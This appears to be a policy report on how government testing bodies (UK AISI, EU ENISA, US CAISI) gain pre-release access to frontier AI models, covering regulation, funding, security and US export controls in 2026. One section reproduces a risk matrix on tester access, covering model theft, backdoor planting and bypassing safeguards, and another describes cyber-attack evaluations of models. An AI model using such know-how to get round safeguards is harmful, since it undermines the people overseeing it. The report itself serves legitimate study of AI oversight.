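Anthropic presented the first Mythos model in April 2026 and restricted it to vetted organisations through Project Glasswing because it was so good at finding security flaws. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the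 Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Anthropic then told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (1 June 2026). The Commission did not confirm that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it until 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced the original model and more than three months after it agreed to give ENISA access.

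The US government caused part of the delay. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version of the same model. The government lifted the order on 30 June, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. An EU official admitted that the EU could have similar trouble getting access to future models. These restrictions could explain much of the wait after mid-June, but not the weeks in April and May before Anthropic agreed.

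Security may have added to the delay. Techzine reports months of wrangling over the nature and scope of ENISA's access, and says ENISA may use the model only for defence. The EU was still building a secure platform for testing advanced models and expected to finish it by the end of 2026. A developer could reasonably hesitate to hand over a powerful hacking tool before the platform was ready. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether this was one of its concerns.

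OpenAI moved faster than Anthropic under the same law. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reported that ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model. ENISA also got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. Fear of the AI Act alone cannot explain why Anthropic took so much longer. The comparison somewhat favours OpenAI, though, because it had released GPT-6 Astra generally, while Mythos 5 has never been on general release.

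OpenAI had also offered the Commission itself access to a new model before the enforcement powers began. This is evidence against a general rule that developers keep their models from regulators. But OpenAI presented the offer as a way to help defend European institutions and infrastructure, and ENISA's access to Mythos was for defence too. A company may be willing to give a regulator access to a model for cybersecurity but reluctant to let it examine the same model for breaches of the law.

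The prospect of compulsion may even have helped ENISA get access. Anthropic agreed to this after Regnier's warning, and ENISA began testing within weeks of the powers taking effect. The Commission has not said whether the pressure led to the agreement. ENISA got its access by agreement, while the power to examine models belongs to the Commission under Article 92 of the AI Act. The Next Web wrongly attributed that power to Article 55, and described ENISA's tests as one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was designed to create.

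A tester without regulatory powers isn't guaranteed access either, since Anthropic gave its later Mythos 5.1 to neither ENISA nor AISI. American developers work with CAISI even though its parent department can restrict their exports, as it did in June. They can't avoid their home government as easily as they can avoid a regulator in Brussels.

### Britain's defence of voluntary access

British ministers have defended voluntary testing since the Bletchley summit. In December 2023 Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a law takes about a year to pass in Britain, while the next models would arrive within six months (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). She also cited the companies' voluntary agreement to testing as a sign of good faith. She said that every country would have to legislate eventually, and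 that officials in Brussels had told her the EU AI Office would need two to three years to become fully functional. The office gained its enforcement powers two years and eight months after she spoke.

AISI relied on developers' good faith, and in 2024 MPs voiced concern that it had been unable to get access to some unreleased models. This doesn't fit well with the idea that developers mainly avoid regulators, because AISI could not fine them or delay a release. They might have worried that its findings would lead to new laws, but that is speculation. The lack of access fits the opposing argument better, since AISI could not require developers to provide it.

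The Labour government that took office in July 2024 later promised AISI a statutory footing and the mandatory agreements that Peter Kyle announced in 2025. By 2026 the government sounded much less eager. *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, includes evidence that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave in February. Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, put it to him that Britain had no system of prior approval for AI like the one for medicines. Narayan replied that most British regulation checks compliance after release, and that AISI adds an understanding of models before release.

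When asked in the same session about putting AISI on a statutory footing, he said he had seen no reason to think its design needed reform to improve its access, but would keep the matter under review. He gave similar answers later. In April he wrote that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records that when an MP asked in May whether relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient, Narayan pointed to existing regulations and new powers over chatbots. Neither the regulations nor the new powers would require a developer to give AISI an unreleased model.

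Narayan made his fullest defence on 8 July, and the transcript is in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, argued that AISI could not compel companies to hand over models and was therefore testing none of them. Narayan answered that AISI had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had pre-release access because of a statute, and only Britain among those countries had such access to these companies' closed models.

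Narayan credited this to AISI's capability, and asked why the government should replace a method that was working. He also called the access "very tenuous". He was "not at all ruling out" legislation, but wanted ministers to judge any change by its effect on access. His remarks are consistent with a fear that developers would share less with a regulator, though he did not say they would.

His case has gaps. He made the comparison with other countries 25 days before the EU's enforcement powers took effect, so it could not show whether compulsory access works. His claim also covered only three companies. In January an MP had asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).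 Parliament therefore cannot easily find out which developers have refused.

Even the three companies do not always give AISI enough time. Maynard noted that AISI's results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were interim and came from a compressed testing period. Narayan disputed that the evaluations were inadequate and offered the committee further details. The committee wanted to question AISI directly, but two months later it complained that the meeting it had requested in July had been confirmed only that week (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

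Maynard also suggested to the minister that Britain could not stop a model from being released. Narayan agreed that "we cannot stop those models" and said the same of highly capable Chinese models. He argued that Britain should focus on understanding the risks and making society more resilient to them.

### What could a British law change?

The promises made since 2024 involve at least two different laws, one that would put AISI on a statutory footing and another that would require developers to submit models. The comparison with medicines suggests a third law that would go further.

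| Legal change | Could a developer lawfully refuse to let AISI test a model? | Could the government stop a release because of the results? |
|---|---|---|
| A statutory footing alone | Yes | No |
| A duty to submit models before release | No | Not unless the law said so |
| Prior approval, as for medicines | No, if it wanted to release the model in Britain | Yes |

Establishing AISI in law without giving it regulatory powers would mostly affect its relationship with the government. Parliament could define its purpose, prevent a minister from abolishing it, and require it to report on which companies cooperate. Developers would have little reason to become less frank with AISI, unless they saw the law as a first step towards regulation.

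A requirement to submit models would need some penalty for refusal, but AISI would not have to impose it. Another regulator could fine companies that withheld models, while AISI continued to work privately with those that complied. Parliament could also bar regulators from using AISI's findings to punish the developer that supplied the model, which would preserve much of the incentive to be open about flaws. But if a test revealed a serious danger, the government could not then use that evidence against the company responsible.

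A legal duty to submit models for testing would also not guarantee useful cooperation. A company could comply by handing over a finished model a few days before launch, without providing the prototypes, details of known weaknesses and weekly meetings that made the work in 2025 productive. The Commission's regulation partly addresses this by letting the Commission specify the kind of access, the deadline and how fast the model must respond. A British law could do the same, but it would be hard to write a rule that makes engineers share what they know without being asked.

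Narayan told MPs that none of the three companies is incorporated or trains its models in the UK, which limits the government's power to compel them. Parliament could impose a duty on companies that sell models in Britain, as the EU does for its own market, but a developer could respond by releasing its model in Britain later or not at all. Narayan also said Britain has no statutory power over models that Chinese companies publish openly.

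## How do skill, security and personal ties affect who gets access?

A testing body seems more likely to get early access if it is skilled, has a record of working with the developer, and is trusted by the developer to keep a powerful model secure. The best example is from April 2026, when AISI had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and similar bodies in other countries apparently did not. People who move between AI companies and government may also help build trust, but they bring conflicts of interest. No known case shows that a personal tie secured access to a model.

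### Why did AISI get Mythos Preview?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it chose 12 American technology firms as its closest partners and gave access to 40 more organisations, which it did not name, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The Star reported that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get the model for safety testing.

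POLITICO's reporting, summarised by The Decoder, supports this for Europe. Its journalists spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies. Only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model. There is less evidence about Canada, Japan and Singapore, which have their own AI institutes. Some of the 40 unnamed organisations could be foreign.

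The BSI, a national cybersecurity agency, had been in contact with Anthropic about Mythos for several weeks before the announcement, according to Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă*. The agency's head, Claudia Plattner, said the conversations had given it meaningful insight into how the model worked. Despite this early contact, the BSI received only a briefing, not the access to the model that AISI had.

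The AI Security Institute (AISI) could offer hacking tests that it had already run on earlier frontier models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that AISI has measured AI hacking skills since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden data, and later built simulated networks. An attack on one of these networks takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, which AISI knew because it had tested earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models on the same attack. A new institute would have had to build such a network and test older models on it before it could offer Anthropic the same comparison.

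The British government has given the most direct explanation of why developers give AISI early access. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI "is very well respected by developers. That is why it has early access", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). She added that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before release. But ministers have an interest in crediting their own institute, and they do not speak for Anthropic.

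Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was interested in offering Mythos to governments allied with the United States, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. That would explain why Anthropic ruled out some countries, but not why it picked Britain over Germany, Canada or Japan.

CEPA gives more weight to people and alliances. It argues that AISI won the companies' trust partly by hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading labs. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. He also described its partnership with the US government as "very robust", thanks to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance may well have made Anthropic more comfortable, but it can't be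 the whole explanation, since Canada is also a member and was a founding member of the international network of AI institutes. CEPA's article isn't a neutral source, because Bradley was praising an institute he helped build and the article's author held a fellowship funded by Google.

Anthropic had also signed a non-binding memorandum with the British government in February 2025, which the appointments watchdog, ACOBA, describes in *Business Appointment Application* (2025). The memorandum covers work with AISI on capabilities and security risks, as well as the use of Claude in public services and support for British startups. Anthropic therefore had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government, and these are hard to separate from its respect for AISI's testers.

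Events in September suggest that skill and good relations are of little use to a foreign tester when a developer isn't sharing a model outside its own country. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. There is no sign that AISI had become less skilled since April, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release at around the same time. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

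### Money, staff and computing power

Press reports have contrasted AISI's £360 million in government funding with about $10 million for CAISI. The two figures cover different periods, so they don't show that AISI has 48 times as much money. The Star gave no period for the £360 million, but it is almost certainly a total for several years. AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, and at that rate £360 million would last almost five and a half years. The total may include the £240 million that the government allocated to AISI in June 2025, as reported in Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

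CAISI's $10 million is for a single year. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 budget, which allows "up to $10,000,000" to expand NIST's AI work through CAISI, out of at least $55 million for AI research and measurement across NIST. Members of Congress cited the same figures when they asked for more money in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

The Trump administration asked Congress for $16 million more for CAISI in the 2027 fiscal year, which would bring its budget to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $11 million of the increase would fund evaluations of American and foreign AI systems. Another $5 million would pay for publishing evaluations of frontier models and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

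| Body | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £360m | Not stated; probably several years |
| AISI | £240m | Spending Review settlement of June 2025 |
| AISI | £66m (about $88m) | One financial year |
| CAISI | Up to $10m | Fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) |
| CAISI | $27m requested | Fiscal year 2027 |

AISI's annual budget is roughly nine times CAISI's. The gap in resources may be smaller than that, because CAISI can call on specialists whom other agencies pay. Its TRAINS Taskforce includes people from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

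American officials accept that CAISI is short of money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Congressman Jay Obernolte, who is sponsoring a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That would give it slightly more funding than AISI.

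CAISI has agreements with five leading American developers, though its budget is a fraction of AISI's, so money clearly isn't what gets it access. A foreign institute probably needs money more, because it has to offer a developer something that the developer's own government does not.

AISI has spent much of its money on people. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. The Star reported roughly 100 employees in total in May, so either the institute has grown or the newspaper's figure was imprecise. The American budget request would pay for 34 new AI posts, though the committee's summary does not give CAISI's current headcount.

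AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, which is high for the British civil service but low for the AI industry. The Star reported that many of them had turned down multimillion-dollar packages. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and one of its research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. People with this experience know how a developer builds and releases a model, so they have a better idea of what to ask for. But AISI's website does not describe any of the leaders it lists as a former Anthropic employee, so ties between former colleagues are not an obvious explanation for AISI's access to Mythos.

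AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares these with other researchers, and their value is not part of its budget. The facilities are probably most useful for AISI's own research and for testing open-weight models, since a closed model normally runs on its developer's computers.

### How does a tester show it can keep a model safe?

In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues use this case to illustrate accidental exposure, one of the risks in their matrix, which they use to rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the access is a primary way to carry out an attack that would otherwise be much harder. Medium means it makes the attack meaningfully easier, and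 low means it helps only indirectly.

The table gives their ratings for three of the types of access. A dash means that they considered the combination not applicable.

| Danger | Sending prompts | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High |
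| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the test | Medium | – | High |

Someone who can read the weights can copy them and keep the model permanently, and someone who can change them could strip out the safeguards or plant a backdoor that affects everyone who uses the model later. A tester that wants deeper access therefore has to offer better security. The ratings are only indicative. They rest on published research, reported incidents and expert consultations, and they do not cover government testers.

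Sending prompts is one of the safest kinds of access in the matrix, but it may not be as safe with a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of what a user could do with it. Someone who stole a tester's login could do serious damage without access to the weights. The matrix has one rating for stolen logins, whatever the model can do, although Hurel and colleagues accept that the ratings could change with the context.

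They recommend different protections for different dangers. To prevent theft, a developer can keep the weights in a secure computing environment that blocks exports, and the two sides can agree to screen staff, log sessions and destroy data afterwards. Login details should expire automatically when a test ends. A tester that discovers a dangerous capability should have to tell the developer within a set number of hours, and responsible disclosure agreements should govern how it reports flaws.

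Session logs would conflict with AISI's early agreement that companies would not log its tests. Without logs, a developer has to rely more on the tester's security.

Government bodies have an advantage because they can draw on people and facilities that already handle secrets. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in May 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Kyle (2025) told MPs in a letter that the institute works closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on AI that could have both civilian and military uses. The institute also draws on the National Cyber Security Centre and has a team that studies criminal misuse with the Home Office. CAISI has similar links through its taskforce, and its agreements allow testing in classified environments.

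How much any of this mattered to Anthropic in April is unclear. AISI's report on Mythos Preview covers the tests in detail, but not the staff's security clearances, the premises or the confidentiality terms. AISI also did not disclose whether Anthropic saw the findings before publication. Seeing a report early would let a developer correct errors in it and fix flaws before attackers read about them, but the developer might also press the tester to soften the wording.

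There is better evidence that access continued once a developer and a government tester had worked together. After the first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, which did better on AISI's cyber tests. In March the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament that close collaboration with developers made it possible to share information about risks, according to Parallel Parliament. A company that has seen a tester handle one model without a leak has some reason to trust it with the next, and the tester is better prepared after each round. New institutes are at a disadvantage because they can't build a record without access.

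The EU's talks with Anthropic show that governments have security worries too. Mediafax reported that one open question in ENISA's negotiations over Mythos was how much access Anthropic would get to European systems while the agency used the model. ENISA wanted Mythos for defence, which could mean using it on real networks. AISI ran its cyber tests on simulated networks, so Anthropic did not need to see anything sensitive belonging to the British state, which probably made AISI's access simpler to arrange.

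A developer can also get into trouble for choosing the wrong recipient. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said that Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign organisation directly linked to China's ruling party. The administration then threatened Anthropic with export controls and imposed them in June. Whether or not the White House's claim was true, the episode gave developers another reason to prefer testers that Washington already trusts.

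### Do personal ties help?

AISI depends on people who know the industry, and some of them have had financial interests in it. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute. The Star reported that the company's value could soon reach $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the start of 2023, although new investors would have diluted an early stake. A chair who still held shares could have gained far more from a favourable test result than from his job.

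Selling shares does not remove every conflict of interest. Some staff describe their time at AISI as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave, and AI companies are obvious next employers. A tester who hopes to work for Anthropic may not want to embarrass it. There is no evidence that this has affected AISI's findings, and the institute has reported major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested.

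The best-documented case of someone moving from government to a developer is Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister and became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. He had to seek advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which examined jobs that former ministers wanted to take. ACOBA saw "a reasonable concern" that people would think his appointment gave Anthropic unfair access to the government. It noted that, outside large events, he had met the company only once as prime minister, at a round table in May 2023, and that the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. Sunak said he would give his pay to charity.

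ACOBA set conditions on Rishi Sunak's work for Anthropic for two years from the day he left office in July 2024. He could not lobby the government for the company, contact officials on its behalf, or advise it on bids for British government contracts. His advice had to concern strategy, economics and geopolitics, and could not conflict with his time as prime minister. He also had to keep what he had learned in government confidential indefinitely.

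These conditions still applied when AISI got Mythos Preview in April 2026. They were designed to stop Sunak from using his government contacts to help Anthropic, not to stop an adviser from persuading Anthropic to help AISI. But his role is unlikely to explain AISI's access, because AISI and its American counterpart had published a joint pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model in November 2024, almost a year before he took the job.

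MPs raised a similar concern about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and planned to stay on after joining Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and described Clifford's new job as a global lobbying role in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan dated 4 September. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic through ARIA.

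She asked about ARIA's independence and did not suggest that Clifford had helped AISI get models. That summer, the government had announced that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. Neither this closer tie to the centre of power nor the connection to Clifford got AISI access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three days before she wrote.

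In the United States, a past job at Anthropic appears to have counted against the person chosen to lead CAISI. The Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, in April 2026 and replaced him almost immediately. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a department official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction while he was still being onboarded. But MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

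If the Post was right, the White House saw the kind of experience that AISI recruits for as a liability. A former lab employee may favour the company or still have friends or shares there, but a testing body that excludes everyone from the leading labs will struggle to find people who understand their models. Selling shares and stepping aside from decisions about a former employer would reduce the conflict of interest without losing the expertise.

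Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July, and the head of NIST was due to take over as acting director. Developers' cooperation does not seem to have depended on personal trust in CAISI's director, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI less than two weeks after news of Fall's appointment.

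## How much does a developer's own government decide?

The US government can stop American developers from sharing models with foreign testers, and in 2026 it began to influence which testers got them and when. In June it used export controls to cut off all foreign users from two Anthropic models. In September it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Britain announced in October that it had kept its early access, and AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Apart from the export controls, Washington relied mostly on requests, which the companies could lawfully have refused but had good reasons to accept.

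### What did the June executive order change?

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described CAISI's May agreements with developers as a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. It also mentioned reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance, which would require companies to get official approval before releasing a model.

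President Trump settled on a milder approach in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June. It lets developers choose whether to show the government a model early (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The order applies to "covered frontier models", a category based only on cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Several agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, makes that decision after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not be able to tell whether its model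 qualifies, but it can ask the government during development.

NIST has only a small part in this. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work, and the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is one of several officials they consult. The order does not mention CAISI.

A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a company gives the government a finished model on 1 March, shares it with partners 30 days later, and launches it publicly three weeks after that, on 21 April. The government would have the model for 51 days before the public gets it. A foreign tester would have three weeks with the model if it counted as a trusted partner,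 but otherwise might have no time with it before the launch.

The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, whose early access is supposed to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order contains nothing about allied governments or foreign testing bodies, so it neither guarantees nor rules out early access for AISI.

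The order's section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, so a developer could launch one without showing it to the government and without breaking the order. But this limit applies only to that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control. The Commerce Department used export control against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

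### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 was available to everyone, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said it was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. AISI had used both models before the launch.

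On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Gold reported for CNN, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, that the company responded by pulling the models. The shutdown may have gone further than the order because a company that serves the public can't easily check its users' nationality. Anthropic also had little time to find another solution. A peer said in a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded by Westminster Brief, that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act.

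The White House had accused Anthropic of giving an organisation linked to China's ruling party access to an earlier Mythos model. Gold also reported fears in Washington and on Wall Street about the new models' hacking abilities. Either concern could explain the order, but the government didn't have to cut off allied testers to address it. On its face, an order covering every foreign national would have included AISI's British staff.

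According to Techzine, the order ended on 30 June, after which Anthropic still offered Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. Yet AISI ran Mythos 5 in the cyber exercise of 25–28 July, described in eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, so either AISI had an exception or the restriction never applied to government testers.

Export controls are the most forceful tool the US government has used in this area. It applied them within three days of a launch, without a new law, and the company could not lawfully refuse. The controls came too late to prevent AISI's pre-release tests, but an earlier order could have done so.

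### How voluntary was the limit on GPT-5.6?

About two weeks later, OpenAI received a request from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They wanted the company to start by giving GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

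OpenAI agreed, and it may have seen good reasons for caution, since Gold's source said that the company and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. It had also just watched Anthropic withdraw its best models. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said at a briefing about the launch that the voluntary process promised in the executive order did not exist yet, and concludes that working with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary". The request had no legal force, but OpenAI could not know what would happen if it refused.

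Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which organisations could join their restricted-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak respectively. They now need government approval for their lists of members, according to a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter and cited in TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. An official disputed this, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*.

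The two accounts can both be true, because a company can keep the formal decision and still remove any partner that the White House dislikes. The executive order also provides for joint selection, which gives officials a regular opportunity to object. If CNBC's sources are right, a foreign organisation has to satisfy both the developer and Washington to join one of these programmes.

### The August testing framework

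White House officials met technology companies on 4 August to finalise the review process that the order required. The process covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the main American developers of such models. Three of the sources for the press report summarised in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* also said the review would leave out open models.

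Excluding open models makes sense if the main aim is to control who gets a model first, because publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone at once. It makes less sense if the aim is to catch dangers. Testing before release matters more for an open model, because a company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards later, but nobody can recall published weights. The White House has not publicly explained the exclusion, which may simply reflect how far open models were behind the best closed ones.

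The White House had still not published the framework in September. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that prominent organisations on the left and right had jointly asked for its release and warned that a lack of accountability would reduce public trust. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether it has rules for foreign testers, how long reviews last, or what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

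| US action in 2026 | Could the developer lawfully refuse? | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Yes | The government's early look and the choice of trusted partners |
| Export controls, 12 June | No | Foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Request about GPT-5.6, reported 25 June | Yes | How many organisations got the model at first |
| Testing framework, finalised 4 August | Apparently, though the text is secret | Review of closed models before release |
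| Request about AISI, reported 24 September | Apparently | Whether AISI could test before the US government had finished |

### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported the following week that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the FT also reported that Anthropic had given access to comparable American organisations. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and aligning themselves with the Trump administration.

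Two days after the Mythos 5.1 launch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested. Britain's Cabinet Office cited this test as evidence that AISI was still working closely with the industry. Astra was not obviously safer to share, since it was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the initial release to businesses so they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

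AISI's loss over Mythos 5.1 was important but limited. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, with extra safeguards for cyber and biology, and was available for general use from 1 September. AISI could therefore have studied Fable 5.1 after the launch like any other customer, but it would not have had the less restricted Mythos 5.1 or the chance to report flaws before the launch.

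The new model was also only somewhat better at hacking than Mythos 5, which AISI had already tested. In an Anthropic test based on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. In another test, on open-source software, it achieved the highest grade of attack on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. A government that had seen the earlier model's results would probably not have been shocked by the new ones.

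Other outsiders did test Fable 5.1. According to the system card, METR examined how well the model could do AI research, and three private organisations attacked its safeguards. One of these, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's account of this safeguard testing mentions no government body. Anthropic says external testing is part of the framework it uses to comply with California's AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice. Private testers can do that work, so Anthropic could still have its models tested by outsiders if it lost AISI's help.

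AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in his September letter that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI spoke daily with its industry partners, including Anthropic. The passages the press quoted do not mention the White House.

De Zoete also argued that AISI's trusted relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Kanishka Narayan made a stronger claim in July, that AISI had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from three companies. De Zoete's standard is defensible if AISI is trying to follow the technology as a whole, since it had tested Astra, but less reassuring if AISI is trying to find flaws in each powerful model before people can exploit them.

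### The White House request

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices behind the GPT-5.6 request.

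A senior official told Politico that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers partly because the administration wanted time to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* also reported this reason. The official's other reason was that the developers were American, and the official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

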